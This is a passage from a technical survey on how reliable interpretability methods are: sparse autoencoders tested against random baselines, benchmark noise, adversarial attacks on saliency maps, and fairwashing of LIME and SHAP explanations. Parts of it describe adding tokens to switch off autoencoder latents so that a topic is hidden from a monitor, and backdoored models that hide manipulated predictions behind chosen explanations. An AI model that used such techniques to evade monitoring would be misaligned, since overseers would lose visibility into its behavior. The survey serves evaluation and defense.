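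They trained autoencoders on Pythia, a family of open models with between 70 million and 6.9 billion parameters, and on randomized copies of the same models. In one copy, they replaced every weight with a random number, keeping the mean and variance of each weight matrix. Another copy kept the trained *embeddings*, the vectors that represent each token (a word or part of a word). A third used the weights from before training. As a control, they gave the trained model a new random vector each time a token occurred, so that no token had a consistent representation.

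They sampled 100 latents from each autoencoder. Llama 3.1, a language model with 70 billion parameters, described each latent from texts that activated it. It then judged, using only the description, whether highlighted words in other texts were the ones that activated the latent. The score is the AUC, so 0.5 is chance.

For the 6.9-billion-parameter model, the scores for the trained and randomized versions overlapped, and the control scored near chance. The trained version's advantage was larger in the smallest models. Measures of how well the autoencoders rebuilt the activations were also broadly similar for the two versions.

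The labels for a random network can be accurate. The word "never" still has a consistent effect on a random network's activations, so a latent can respond to it and be correctly labeled "the word never". The label describes a property of the text that the network preserves. Heap and colleagues speculate that language is already sparse, since most words are rare, and that random networks preserve this sparsity or even add to it.

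Entropy, which measures how widely a latent's activation spreads over different tokens, did separate the trained models from the randomized ones. A latent that responds to a single token has an entropy of 0 bits, and one that responds equally to eight tokens has 3 bits. In the trained models, entropy rose from layer to layer, as one would expect if later layers represent more abstract ideas. In the randomized models, it was usually lower, and the latents did not become more complex with depth. But high entropy alone is not a sign of quality, because the noise control had high entropy too.

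### Partly random autoencoders

Korznikov, Galichin and colleagues (2026), in *Sanity Checks for Sparse Autoencoders*, reversed the comparison in February 2026. They kept the trained language model and made part of the autoencoder random. An autoencoder has an *encoder*, which determines when each latent is active, and a *decoder*, which gives each latent a direction in the space of activations. They trained three baselines:

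- *Frozen decoder*: the directions stay at random values, and the encoder learns.
- *Soft-frozen decoder*: the directions can move, but must keep a cosine similarity of at least 0.8 with their random starting values.
- *Frozen encoder*: the weights that determine when a latent is active stay random, and only thresholds and directions change.

The main tests used autoencoders with 73,728 latents, about 160 of them active at a time, on Google's Gemma-2-2B. Korznikov and colleagues report that the baselines roughly matched the fully trained autoencoder on three tests. The baselines scored 0.87 on interpretability, against 0.90 for the trained autoencoder. They scored 0.69 against 0.72 on *sparse probing*, which picks the single latent that best predicts a property such as a text's sentiment and measures its accuracy. On *causal editing*, they scored 0.73 against 0.72. Researchers do this test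 by replacing some latents for "Paris" with those for "Tokyo", after which the model should place Paris in Japan without changing its other answers about the city.

Chance is 0.5 on the first two tests, so the baselines achieved about nine-tenths of the trained autoencoder's advantage over chance. The interpretability and editing figures come from the soft-frozen decoder baseline, while the probing figure comes from the frozen one. The table gives averages over three training runs for one type of autoencoder.

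| Autoencoder | Share of variance rebuilt | Sparse probing | Causal editing |
|---|---|---|---|
| Fully trained | 0.85 | 0.72 | 0.72 |
| Frozen decoder | 0.57 | 0.69 | 0.55 |
| Soft-frozen decoder | 0.79 | 0.66 | 0.73 |
| Frozen encoder | 0.48 | 0.64 | 0.64 |

No baseline matched the trained autoencoder on every measure. Across all the models and layers that Korznikov and colleagues tested, the trained autoencoder was significantly better in 41 of 60 comparisons on probing and editing, and in all 30 on reconstructing the activations.

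The soft-frozen decoder is also less random than it sounds. A direction with a cosine similarity of 0.8 to its starting point can have a similarity of 0.6 to a direction perpendicular to that starting point, so training can still change it considerably. Training can also change the encoder freely. The encoder determines when a latent is active, which the interpretability score depends on, so a random encoder is the harder test. Scores did fall in that test, with only about 30% of the latents scoring above 0.7. However, tightening the decoder's limit from 0.8 to 0.95, which allows a similarity of at most 0.31 to a perpendicular direction, lowered the editing score only from 0.73 to 0.68.

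### A test with known features

Real language models have no list of true features to compare with, so Korznikov and colleagues made artificial activations. Each had 100 dimensions and was a sum of about 20 features, drawn from a set of 3,200 random directions. They trained four types of autoencoder with 3,200 latents each.

When all features were equally common, three of the four types reconstructed about 67% of the variance but recovered almost none of the features. For one type, only 3 of the 3,200 features matched a latent with a cosine similarity above 0.8. The fourth type, TopK, which keeps a fixed number of latents for each input, recovered 99.9%. When some features were much rarer than others, as in real data, all four types reconstructed 71% of the variance. TopK recovered 43% of the features and the others recovered 7–9%, nearly all of them among the most frequent.

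With 32 times as many directions as dimensions, many different sparse combinations can approximate the same activation, so a good reconstruction doesn't identify the true one. TopK's success shows that recovery is possible, at least when the data are simple, but it may not carry over to real models, where partly random versions of TopK were also competitive. Paulo and Belrose trained the same autoencoder from different random starting points and found that the runs shared only about 30% of their features. *Active Budget Can Kill Sensitivity* (Huang, Jiang and colleagues, 2026) found that a latent that responds to a text can fail to respond to a paraphrase of it.

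### How noisy are the benchmarks?

If a trained autoencoder beats a random one by only 0.03, the noise in the score matters. In *Are Sparse Autoencoder Benchmarks Reliable?*, Chanin (2026) audited SAEBench, the standard set of tests for autoencoders. Chanin ran each test five times on the same autoencoder with different random seeds, then calculated how far apart two single scores must be for the difference to count as reliable. The threshold was 0.016 for interpretability and 0.035 for sparse probing with one latent. As a rough guide, Korznikov and colleagues' interpretability gap of 0.03 is larger than the noise from random seeds, but their probing gap is not.

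Two of the tests, *targeted probe perturbation* and *spurious correlation removal*, had worse problems. Both delete latents and measure the effect on a classifier. At some settings, their scores fell as training continued, which would imply that a barely trained autoencoder is better than a finished one. Chanin also used the true features of artificial data to build a perfect autoencoder for it. Spurious correlation removal ranked this autoencoder below 11 of 35 trained ones. Chanin advises against using either test.

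Sparse probing did better. On the artificial data, its scores rose as the autoencoders recovered the true features better, with rank correlations between 0.48 and 0.87 for features they could be expected to learn. A newer version, sae-probes, which uses 113 data sets instead of 5, lowered the threshold from 0.035 to 0.004. Small design changes are still hard to judge. When Chanin trained four similar autoencoders from three seeds each, only 7 of 34 metrics showed differences between the designs that were clearly larger than chance.

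### A weak metric or an empty tool?

These studies support the conclusion that a high average score doesn't show that an autoencoder has found something the language model learned, but they don't show that autoencoders find nothing. Korznikov and colleagues say explicitly that they are criticizing the evaluation methods, not judging the approach itself. Heap and colleagues accept that some latents in trained models clearly come from learned computation.

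Some comparisons between trained and random models also support the defenders. In 2023, Bricken and colleagues found that interpretability scores clearly separated a trained one-layer transformer from a random one. In 2024, Karvonen and colleagues found that autoencoders extracted much more structure from a trained chess model than from a random one. Heap and colleagues reply that chess differs from language because a useful concept, such as a knight fork, need not be rare. This reply partly helps the defenders, because if readable features are easy to get from text because words are already sparse, a domain without that advantage is a better test of what the tool adds.

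An autoencoder on a random network is arguably doing its job when it finds single-word features, because there is nothing deeper to find. But that doesn't justify the score, which is nearly as high for these simple features as for the features of a trained model. It also doesn't help someone who wants to rely on one particular latent, for example to monitor a model for deception. Average scores can't show that this latent is real, and in the tests on artificial data, an autoencoder can rebuild most of the variance with mostly wrong directions.

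### Choosing a null model

A *null model* is a comparison case that lacks the thing the explanation is supposed to reveal. The right choice depends on the claim:

| Null model | What a difference from it shows |
|---|---|
| The same network with all weights random | The explanation depends on something the network learned |
| The same network with one layer random | The explanation depends on that layer |
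| A network trained on shuffled labels | The explanation depends on how inputs relate to labels |
| A trained language model with a partly random autoencoder | Training the random part adds something |
| A trained model that receives noise | The score responds to consistent patterns in the input |

The null model should otherwise resemble the real one. Heap and colleagues' first randomized copy preserved the scale of the trained weights. On several measures, it was closer to the trained model than the original starting weights were, so comparing the trained model with the starting weights alone would have exaggerated the effect of training. For images, Yona and Greenfeld's work suggests adding a task in which the picture contains other objects besides the relevant one.

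The analyst should then run the whole procedure on the null model, including every step between the raw scores and the published result. For a saliency map, that includes taking absolute values and rescaling the colors, since absolute values alone can make two unrelated maps look similar. For an autoencoder, it includes choosing which latents to label, writing the labels and scoring them. If people normally look only at the ten best latents, they should look at the random model's ten best too. Small models require a moderate amount of compute. Each of Korznikov and colleagues' autoencoders took about 12 hours to train on one graphics processor.

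They recommend reporting the gap for each metric separately, with several seeds, instead of a single pass or fail. The uncertainty estimate should cover variation across new training runs as well as across repeated scoring of the same autoencoder. In Chanin's audit, a difference of 0.004 in the causal editing score was large enough to be reliable when the autoencoder stayed the same, but the score's standard deviation across Korznikov and colleagues' training runs was about 0.05.

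A gap that is not statistically significant also does not prove that two cases are equal. In the probing comparison of 0.72 with 0.69, the standard deviations over three runs were 0.026 and 0.014, which gives a 95% confidence interval of about −0.02 to 0.08 for the gap. The data are therefore compatible with no advantage from training the decoder and with an advantage more than twice the one observed.

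## Can a small change to the input change the explanation but not the prediction?

An explanation can depend on what a model has learned and still be unstable. If two inputs look the same to a person and get the same prediction, most users expect the same explanation for both. Researchers have found exceptions in photographs, sound recordings and text. Formally, the explanation at $x$ is unstable if there is another input $x'$ with

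$$\|x'-x\|\le\varepsilon,\qquad |f(x')-f(x)|\le\eta,\qquad \|g(f,x')-g(f,x)\|\ge\Delta$$

Here $f$ is the model and $g$ is the explainer. The limits $\varepsilon$ and $\eta$ are small, and $\Delta$ is a difference large enough to mislead a reader. Each study uses its own values for these three numbers, so results are hard to compare.

### Slope and curvature

A function of one variable is enough to show how this can happen:

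$$f(x)=x+0.01\sin(100x),\qquad f'(x)=1+\cos(100x)$$

A plot of $f$ looks like a straight line, because the ripple never moves $f$ more than 0.01 away from $x$. But the gradient is 2 at $x=0$ and almost 0 at $x=0.031$. Between these two points the prediction rises by only 0.031, while the feature goes from important to irrelevant by this measure.

For a small step $\delta$,

$$f(x+\delta)-f(x)\approx f'(x)\,\delta,\qquad f'(x+\delta)-f'(x)\approx f''(x)\,\delta$$

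The change in the prediction depends on the slope, and the change in the gradient depends on the curvature. In this example the slope never exceeds 2, but the curvature reaches 100. A finer ripple has more curvature. The function $x+0.0001\sin(10{,}000x)$ stays within 0.0001 of the line $y=x$, so an ordinary accuracy test would not detect the ripple, yet its gradient varies between 0 and 2.

With many features, the second derivative is a matrix $H$, the Hessian, and an input change $\delta$ changes the gradient by about $H\delta$. An attacker can choose a $\delta$ that is at right angles to the gradient, so the prediction stays almost the same, but that still makes $H\delta$ large.

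Many image networks consist of units that set negative values to zero. Sarpong and Commey point out that the prediction of such a network is piecewise linear, so its gradient is constant within each piece and jumps where two pieces meet. The function $\max(x_1,x_2)$ has such a jump where $x_1=x_2$. Its gradient is (1, 0) at (1, 0.99) and (0, 1) at (0.99, 1), although the prediction is 1 at both points. Integrated gradients with baseline (0, 0) also move all the credit from one feature to the other. The Shapley values hardly change, from (0.505, 0.495) to (0.495, 0.505), because they also take into account what the model predicts when the larger feature is missing.

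### The first attacks

In *Interpretation of Neural Networks is Fragile*, Ghorbani, Abid and Zou (2017) took 512 photographs that a network had classified correctly and changed each pixel value by at most 8 levels out of 255. Even when the changes were random, on average less than 30% of the 1,000 most important pixels remained in the top 1,000. Changes designed to alter the explanation were far more effective, and they did not change the label or significantly affect the network's confidence. Of the explanation methods tested, integrated gradients was the hardest to manipulate.

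A viewer would notice less change than the 30% figure suggests. Random changes mostly reshuffled the importance of individual pixels and kept the map's overall shape, whereas the designed changes could move the whole highlighted area. Ghorbani and colleagues also attacked influence functions, and on average only two of the five most influential training images stayed in the top five.

They attribute part of the problem to the number of pixels. Suppose a unit adds up $d$ inputs with weights of equal size whose squares sum to 1. If every input changes by $\varepsilon$ in the worst direction, the sum changes by $\varepsilon\sqrt d$. A color image of 224 × 224 pixels has 150,528 values, so $\sqrt d$ is about 388. In a model with only one such unit, all the feature scores would rise or fall together and their ranking would stay the same. Deeper networks combine many units, so the ranking can change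 too.

Dombrowski, Alber and colleagues (2019), in *Explanations can be manipulated and geometry is to blame*, showed that an attacker can also choose the new explanation. For example, they altered a picture of a dog so that its explanation map matched the one for a picture of a cat. They tested six explanation methods on 100 images each. Every image kept its predicted label, and the median change in the network's output was on the order of 0.001.

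They explain this geometrically. All the inputs with the same output form a surface, and the gradient is at right angles to that surface. If the surface bends sharply, a short move along it turns the gradient a long way. For a smooth network, they prove that

$$\|h(p)-h(p_0)\|\le|\lambda_{\max}|\;d(p,p_0)$$

where $h$ is the gradient scaled to length 1, $d$ is the distance along the surface, and $\lambda_{\max}$ is the largest curvature nearby. If the surface is a circle with a radius of 0.01, for example, its curvature is 100, and moving 0.031 along it reverses the gradient. The proof covers only the gradient method, although the other five methods were open to manipulation in the experiments too.

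Dombrowski and colleagues also describe an earlier test by Kindermans and colleagues that doesn't involve curvature. The test adds a constant to the input and adjusts the network's first layer to cancel it, so the outputs stay the same, but some explanations change. Switching units has a similar effect. Suppose a model's output is twice the temperature in degrees Celsius. At 10 degrees, multiplying the gradient by the input gives a score of 20. If the temperature is given in kelvins, the same model is $2K-546.3$ and the score becomes 566.3. The gradient alone is 2 in both cases.

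### Newer results for images and sound

The early attacks needed access to the network. Pesce, Wei and Mengaldo (2025), in *EXIAA*, presented an attack that needs only the network's predictions and explanations. They tested it on saliency maps, integrated gradients and a version of SHAP, using two image networks. The attack altered the explanations significantly more than random noise of the same nominal strength did, especially in the transformer-based network. However, at some strengths the changes were quite visible, and the attacked images resembled the originals slightly less than the noisy ones did, which gives the attack some advantage in the comparison.

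In *The Perceived Fragility of Explanations in Audio Models*, Kitłowski, Wiącek and Modrzejewski studied detectors of fake audio recordings. They report that inaudible changes can distort the heatmaps without changing the detector's prediction.

In *Right Predictions, Misleading Explanations*, Babadi and Karimipour (2026) attacked CLIP, a model that matches images with text. Their heatmaps show how closely each patch of an image matches a given text. Across three image collections and three versions of CLIP, the attack changed class probabilities by at most 0.004. To measure the change in the heatmaps, they compared the top-ranked patches before and after the attack, dividing the number of patches in both sets by the number in either set. This overlap ranged from 0.45 to 0.87. If the two sets are the same size, 62% to 93% of the top patches stayed the same, so the attack changed the heatmaps,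 but most of the highlighted area remained highlighted even in the worst case.

Their evidence that an attacker can steer the heatmap is weaker. The overlap was 0.79 for the full attack and 0.72 when they removed the part that targets the explanation, so by their own measure the heatmap changed more without it. The heatmap is also only loosely connected to the prediction, because the prediction uses a single vector for the whole picture and the heatmap uses separate vectors for the patches. An attacker can therefore change one and leave the other nearly the same, whatever the curvature.

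Some attacks fall outside this question because they change the prediction as well as the explanation. In *Manipulating the Mind's Eye*, Zheng, Li and Liu (2026) made image transformers misclassify pictures and produce attention maps that seemed to justify the wrong label. A manipulated prediction may therefore not come with an odd-looking map. Images they designed using one network also fooled others, with success rates of 79.4% on one transformer and 49.7% on an older type of network.

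### Concept layers

A *concept bottleneck model* first predicts named concepts, such as "curved beak", and then calculates the label from those concepts alone. The explanation is therefore part of the calculation. *When Interpretability Becomes a Liability* (Sridhar, 2026) describes an attack on such a model with 312 concepts and 15 bird species. The attack changes the concepts to change the label, so it isn't a case where the explanation changes and the prediction stays the same either.

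Concept bottlenecks can still have this problem. Sridhar's final step is linear and turns 312 concepts into 15 class scores, so the concepts can change in at least 297 independent directions without affecting any score. For example, a higher value for one concept can offset a lower value for another. This doesn't show whether small changes to a picture can produce such changes in the concepts.

As a defense, Sridhar added a training penalty so that the concepts must change more before the label flips. The table shows four of the settings.

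| Penalty weight | Accuracy | Relative size of the change needed |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 72.2% | 0.46 |
| 0.004 | 77.3% | 0.58 |
| 0.083 | 70.2% | 14.3 |
| 0.1 | 61.6% | 4,250 |

Sridhar's abstract reports an increase from 0.46 to over 4,200 with an accuracy loss of at most 2.2 percentage points, but these results come from different settings. Accuracy fell by 2 points in the setting that reached 14.3, and by more than 10 points in the one that reached 4,250. Accuracy also rose by 5 points under the weakest penalty, so a 2-point difference may be chance. The largest figure has little practical meaning because no picture could produce a change near 4,250. Each concept's value lies between 0 and 1, so two sets of 312 values can be at most 17.7 apart.

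### Sparse autoencoder features

Li, Srinivas and colleagues (2025), in *Interpretability Illusions with Sparse Autoencoders*, tested two open language models, Llama 3 8B and Gemma 2 9B, using autoencoders with about 131,000 latents each. They replaced one token of a sentence or added up to three at the end, then compared the most active latents before and after the change.

Adding tokens reduced the overlap with the original latents by 89% for Llama and 86% for Gemma. Replacing a single token reduced it by 85% and 80%. Imitating the latents of an unrelated sentence was harder. Before the attack, the two sentences shared about 31% of their most active latents on average. Adding tokens raised this overlap by 75% for Llama and 69% for Gemma. These must be relative increases, because adding that many percentage points would bring the average above 100%, so the final overlap was roughly 54%.

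Li and colleagues also tried to switch individual latents on or off. When a latent was in the opposite state on the unrelated sentence, they switched it off in 82–91% of cases and on in 56–63%. This matters for monitoring because someone who wants to hide a topic from a monitor only needs to switch off the right latents.

The researchers tested the language model's comprehension by having it summarize the sentence before and after the change. GPT-4.1-mini compared the summaries and detected no notable difference in 93–100% of the sampled attacks. This test is coarse, because identical summaries can come from different internal activations, which are what the autoencoder describes. Some of the newly active latents may also be correct. In one example, the words added to a sentence about Islamic architecture include "algorithms", so a latent for technology should become active.

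The published version, *Evaluating Adversarial Robustness of Concept Representations in Sparse Autoencoders* (2026), draws the slightly more qualified conclusion that the latents might be unsuitable for monitoring "without further denoising or postprocessing".

### Is the explainer or the model at fault?

Ghorbani and colleagues defend the methods they attacked. A saliency map measures how sensitive the network is at one particular input, and after the change it correctly measures the sensitivity at a different input. In their view, the network is fragile and the explainer is working correctly. The ripple function supports this view, since its gradient is 2 at one point and 0 at the other. If an explainer is meant to report the gradient, returning the same score for both points must be wrong for at least one of them.

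Dombrowski and colleagues propose changing the explanation rather than the network. Baniecki and Biecek describe an open debate about whether repairing explainers or improving models is more effective.

Much of this disagreement is about how large a change the user cares about. If $x$ rises from 0 to 1, the ripple function rises by 0.995, so a score of 1 describes this change well and both gradients describe it badly. Ghorbani and colleagues are right that the gradient is correct, but it measures the effect of a tiny change, which few users want to know. A doctor looking at a heatmap, for example, isn't asking what would happen if one pixel became a thousandth brighter.

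In some cases, the fault is clearly in either the explainer or the model. In the temperature example, the model makes the same predictions in both units, so the change in the explanation comes entirely from the explainer. If a ripple is only an accident of training, a smoother model would predict just as well, and it makes sense to fix the model. With sparse autoencoders, a label such as "Islamic architecture" is a claim about texts. If the latent switches off while the text still discusses Islamic architecture, the label is inaccurate, no matter how sharply the language model's function curves.

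### Defenses and their costs

**Averaging over noisy copies.** SmoothGrad does this with the gradient. For the ripple function, normally distributed noise with standard deviation $s$ gives an average gradient of

$$1+e^{-(100s)^2/2}\cos(100x)$$

With $s=0.01$ the average still ranges from 0.39 to 1.61, but with $s=0.03$ it stays between 0.99 and 1.01. For $\max(x_1,x_2)$, noise of 0.1 on each feature changes the scores at (1, 0.99) from 1 and 0 to 0.53 and 0.47.

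SmoothGrad typically needs 10 to 50 runs per explanation, but an alternative from Dombrowski and colleagues needs only one. It replaces the sharp corners in the network with smooth curves when computing the explanation, while the predictions still come from the original network. Dombrowski and colleagues tested both methods against an attacker who knows about the smoothing and targets the smoothed explanation. Both were substantially more robust than the unsmoothed methods, though the attacks still had some effect.

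Smoothing can also make an explanation less informative about the model. With strong smoothing, the gradient maps looked more like those from guided backpropagation and LRP. Guided backpropagation and common versions of LRP failed the randomization tests, so smoothing may add stability partly by making the maps depend less on the model.

**Combining explainers.** Baniecki and Biecek describe an attack that changed the guided backpropagation map for a picture, but the average of three other methods' maps changed less. The attack targeted only guided backpropagation, so the example doesn't show how well the average would resist an attack designed to change it. Averaging also requires running every method, and the result may be hard to interpret because the methods measure different things.

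A developer can penalize curvature during training by adding the average squared curvature, multiplied by a weight, to the training objective. Suppose the true process is the ripple function. Removing the ripple would increase the average squared error by 0.00005 and reduce the average squared curvature by 5,000. A weight of $10^{-7}$ shrinks the ripple to an eleventh of its size, so the gradient stays between 0.91 and 1.09. The loss of accuracy is tiny here, but it would be larger if sharp changes mattered for the predictions.

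Another approach is to penalize changes in the explanation. Chen, Chen and colleagues (2026), in *Explanation-Guided Adversarial Training for Robust and Interpretable Models*, train a network to give similar Grad-CAM maps for an image and an altered copy. They note that a stable map can still point to the wrong region, so they also train the network to make its map match a reference region. The full method takes 16% more training time. But the altered copies are designed to change the prediction, so the training doesn't directly prepare the network for an attacker who targets the explanation.

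**Certified bounds.** A certificate is a proof that no change below a certain size can alter the result, even if the attacker knows the defense. Anani, Lorenz and colleagues (2025), in *Pixel-level Certified Explanations via Randomized Smoothing*, certify individual pixels. They explain 100 noisy copies of an image and record how often each pixel is among the most important, for example in the top 30%. If they can conclude with 99.9% confidence that a pixel is on the same side of that line for more than 75% of all possible noisy copies, the pixel gets a certificate that holds up to a distance of

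$$R=\sigma\,\Phi^{-1}(0.75)=0.15\times0.674\approx0.10$$

Here $\sigma$ is the standard deviation of the noise and $\Phi^{-1}$ is the inverse of the normal distribution function. The certificate covers the smoothed result, not the explainer's original map.

The distance $R$ is the square root of the sum of the squared pixel changes. If pixel values run from 0 to 1 and the change is spread evenly over a 224 × 224 color image, each value can change by only about 0.00026, or 0.07 of a brightness level. Ghorbani and colleagues allowed changes of up to 8 levels per pixel in their tests, which is about 120 times as much.

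Anani and colleagues tested 12 explanation methods on five image networks. When they applied the methods to the pixels, they could certify almost nothing for most gradient-based methods. LRP and RISE, which measures the effect of random masks, had the best balance of stability, location and faithfulness. When they applied the methods to the last layer, the plain gradient and guided backpropagation were among the most stable, but located the relevant object no better than chance. Their maps were stable because they showed nearly the same grid for every image.

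Jin, Xue and colleagues (2025), in *Probabilistic Stability Guarantees for Feature Attributions*, object that earlier certificates rely on heavily smoothed classifiers and often guarantee very little. They propose a probabilistic guarantee and find that mild smoothing gives a better balance between accuracy and stability. Such a guarantee is useful against accidental changes but offers less protection against an attacker, who can search for the rare change it doesn't cover.

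### Detecting an unstable explanation

An auditor can make harmless changes to an input, such as adding slight noise, and calculate

$$\max_{x'}\frac{\|g(f,x')-g(f,x)\|}{\|x'-x\|}$$

For the ripple function, the points 0 and 0.031 give a ratio of about 64, while the same ratio for the prediction is about 1. The ratio depends on the units, so the auditor should compare it with the ratios for ordinary inputs of the same kind. If only one input has a high ratio, somebody may have altered that input, but if nearly all do, the model or the explainer is a more likely cause.

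Random noise is a weak test of resistance to attack. In the earlier calculation with 150,528 values, the worst change of size $\varepsilon$ shifts the weighted sum by $388\varepsilon$, but a random change of the same size typically shifts it by about $\varepsilon$. An auditor with access to the model should therefore also search for the change that alters the explanation most.

Smoothing can help identify a manipulated input. In Dombrowski and colleagues' experiments, it recovered the original map from a manipulated image. A large difference between the plain and smoothed maps is therefore a warning sign, provided that the difference is smaller for ordinary images.

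Similarly, an auditor who compares several explainers needs to know how much they usually disagree, because some disagreement is normal. Agreement doesn't prove safety either. Babadi and Karimipour report that changes designed for one type of heatmap also altered three others, although those three gave vague maps even for clean images.

It also helps to check where the input came from, because an attacker has to alter it before it reaches the explainer. If a hospital's scanner records a digital fingerprint of each image, staff can check that the file hasn't changed since. A fingerprint doesn't help if the person who supplies the file could have altered it first, as when a customer uploads a photograph of a damaged car to an insurer. The insurer can then take its own photograph and compare the explanations. Changes to text are easier to spot. A reader who sees an odd word at the end of a sentence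 can delete it and run the explainer again.

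## Can the owner of a model make its explanation misleading?

A bank that rejects a loan applicant usually also supplies the explanation, and it may prefer one that doesn't mention gender. Researchers have shown in experiments that a company in this position could make LIME and SHAP produce misleading explanations, and could also mislead human readers.

### What the provider controls

*Manipulation Risks in Explainable AI*, by Goethals, Martens and Evgeniou, lists the points at which a provider can influence an explanation. The provider may control the training data, the model and the input. Even if it can't change these, it can choose the explainer and its settings. If the explainer uses random sampling, the provider can also rerun it until it gets a convenient result. Suppose one run in five leaves out the factor a bank wants to hide. With ten runs, the bank has an 89% chance ($1-0.8^{10}$)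 of getting at least one such explanation.

Goethals and colleagues show how the choice of explainer affects the explanation, using one rejected applicant from an Australian credit data set. They ran several algorithms that search for changes to the applicant's data that would have reversed the decision. One algorithm changed only the entry for a bank account, another changed only the applicant's other investments, and a third changed all 14 features, including sex. All of these explanations can be correct for the same model. Some of the algorithms also let the user list the features that an explanation may include. A provider who leaves sex off the list will never get an explanation that includes it, even if the model uses it.

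A provider might use a misleading explanation to hide discrimination, to blame an accident on a driver instead of a faulty system, or to sell something, for example by telling job applicants that they lack a skill and advertising a course next to the explanation. Goethals and colleagues present these as possible scenarios, not documented cases. A provider seems more likely to choose among accurate explanations than to tamper with a model, because choosing takes little skill and leaves no false statement for an auditor to find.

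### Real inputs and synthetic probes

LIME and SHAP query a model with many synthetic variants of a record and assume that the model responds to them as it does to real records. *Fooling LIME and SHAP* (Slack, Hilgard and colleagues, 2020) is the standard demonstration that this assumption can fail. Many of the variants are unrealistic because they ignore how features depend on one another, so a model can respond to them differently than to real records, and the explanation then describes behavior that real people never encounter.

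The experiments used ProPublica's COMPAS data on criminal defendants, along with data on 1,994 American communities and 1,000 German loan applicants. Each original classifier used a single sensitive feature: race for the defendants, the share of white residents for the communities, and gender for the loan applicants. The altered classifiers were meant to make the same decisions about real cases while appearing to rely on a harmless decoy feature.

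| Data set | LIME ranks the decoy first | SHAP no longer ranks the sensitive feature first | Agreement with the original decisions (models altered to mislead SHAP) |
|---|---|---|---|
| COMPAS | 100% | 84% | 91% |
| Communities | 100% | 100% | 75% |
| German credit | 91% | 85% | 80% |

The models altered to mislead LIME made the same decisions as the originals in every held-out case. SHAP was harder to mislead. With two decoy features instead of one, the sensitive feature dropped out of first place in SHAP's ranking in only 67% of COMPAS cases and 71% of communities. Slack and colleagues attribute this to the rule that SHAP scores must add up to the difference between the prediction and the average prediction, which tends to spread the scores over several features.

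The lower agreement is also a drawback for the owner, since 75% agreement means the altered model makes a different decision in a quarter of cases. But auditors shouldn't rely on this drawback, because when Carmichael and Scheirer (2023) repeated the experiment in *Unfooling Perturbation-Based Post Hoc Explainers*, the models altered to mislead SHAP agreed with the originals in 83% to 99% of cases.

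Changing the explainer's settings did not help much. On the COMPAS data, the altered models misled LIME equally well at every neighborhood width Slack and colleagues tried, and they misled SHAP with both smaller and larger sets of background points. Switching explainers was more useful, because models altered to mislead LIME did not mislead SHAP, although models altered to mislead SHAP sometimes misled LIME too.

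Chauhan, Duguet and colleagues (2025), in *SHLIME*, replicated the COMPAS results almost exactly. They also multiplied the LIME and SHAP scores together and found that the combination was harder to mislead than either method alone. But they tested it only on models designed to mislead one of the two methods, and they acknowledge that a fair comparison would need a model designed to mislead the combination.

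The discrimination in these experiments was easy to see without an explainer. The original COMPAS classifier labeled every African American defendant, and no one else, high-risk, so a count of decisions by race would have exposed it. Real models usually combine many factors, and a difference in outcomes doesn't show which factor caused it, so auditors still have a reason to use explainers.

### Background data and backdoors

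SHAP scores also depend on the background data, so a provider can change them without touching the model. Suppose that a linear credit score subtracts 10 points for women, and that women make up a share $p$ of the background sample. Gender then gets these SHAP scores:

$$\phi_{\text{woman}}=-10\,(1-p),\qquad \phi_{\text{man}}=10\,p$$

If half of the background sample are women, gender gets a score of −5 for women and +5 for men. If 90% are women, the scores are −1 and +9. In the second case, an auditor who sees only the explanations for rejected women would think that gender hardly mattered. The difference between the two scores is 10 either way, so comparing explanations for women and men would reveal the penalty. Having the auditor draw the background sample is safer still.

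Baniecki and Biecek describe research in which a biased choice of background data changed SHAP's results for a whole model. The researchers tried to keep the sample statistically similar to the full data, so a quick comparison may not reveal the bias. In another experiment, changing the data behind a partial dependence plot exaggerated or hid the effect of sex in a model of heart attack risk.

A *backdoor* is a hidden behavior that appears only when the input contains a particular pattern. In *Explainable Artificial Intelligence in Adversarial Environments*, Noppel (2026) shows that a model with a backdoor can normally give correct predictions and ordinary explanations, but give predictions and explanations the attacker chose when the pattern is present. The attacker can thus use the explanation to hide that the prediction was manipulated. Baniecki and Biecek describe an earlier example in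 which adding a sticker to a picture of an otter completely changed the explanation but not the label.

Ordinary test cases can't rule out a backdoor, because a model that has one can still pass a test of a million images if none of them contains the pattern. The risk is greatest when a company buys a model or pays someone else to train it. Baniecki and Biecek list backdoors and poisoned training data among the threats that existing defenses did not clearly address. Noppel has since proposed a way to train models to resist manipulated explanations, but it targets altered inputs.

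### Accurate rules that leave out race

A provider can also explain a model with a short list of rules that imitates its decisions. Aïvodji, Arai and colleagues (2019) use *fairwashing* to mean creating the false impression that a model respects ethical values. They searched for rule lists that agreed with an unfair model but looked fairer. They measured unfairness as the difference between two groups in the share of people who got a favorable prediction.

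For a model that predicted income from American census data, this gap between men and women was 13 percentage points. One rule list agreed with the model on 90.8% of cases but had a gap of 5.8 points. For a model that predicted reoffending, the gap between racial groups was 17 points. A rule list reduced the apparent gap to 8 points, but it agreed with the model on only 74.8% of cases.

Even when a rule list agrees with the model on 90.8% of cases, its gap between women and men can be very different from the model's. If half of the people are women, disagreement on the other 9.2% can change the gap by up to 18 points, which is more than the gap in the original model. An auditor who has the model's decisions should therefore calculate the gap from those, not from the rule list, and check whether the disagreements favor one group.

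Aïvodji, Gambs and colleagues (2021), in *Characterizing the risk of fairwashing*, found that such explanations can also rationalize decisions about new people and can carry over to other models. They concluded that detecting fairwashing will be difficult in practice, and proposed measuring the risk by calculating how much the gap varies among all explanations that agree closely with the model. If the range is wide, a small gap in the one explanation a company presents is weak evidence of fairness.

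Even close agreement doesn't show that the rules use the same features as the model, as Rudin argued about surrogates. In *How do I fool you?*, Lakkaraju and Bastani (2019) tested whether such explanations mislead people who know the subject. They built a model for bail decisions that used race and gender but didn't use the defendant's previous jail time or missed court dates, which are relevant. Each of 41 law students saw either the model or one of three rule lists that agreed with it on 97% to 99% of cases. The students then said whether they trusted the model enough to deploy it.

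| What the students saw | Share who would trust the model |
|---|---|
| The model itself | 9.1% |
| Rules with race, gender and the two relevant facts | 10% |
| Rules with none of these | 70% |
| Rules with the two relevant facts but not race or gender | 88% |

Only about ten students saw each version, so the percentages are rough, but the difference between 9% and 88% is too large to be chance. Students still made the error when warned that the explanations showed correlations and not causes. Six other students could ask for different explanations of the model, such as how it treated defendants of different races, and only one trusted it. That group was very small, but the result suggests that people are harder to mislead when they can ask their own questions.

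Manipulated explanations can also mislead less expert readers. Baniecki and Biecek describe a study in which 140 online participants judged whether a model had correctly classified film reviews as positive or negative, and manipulated explanations misled many of them.

### Why the recipient can hardly tell

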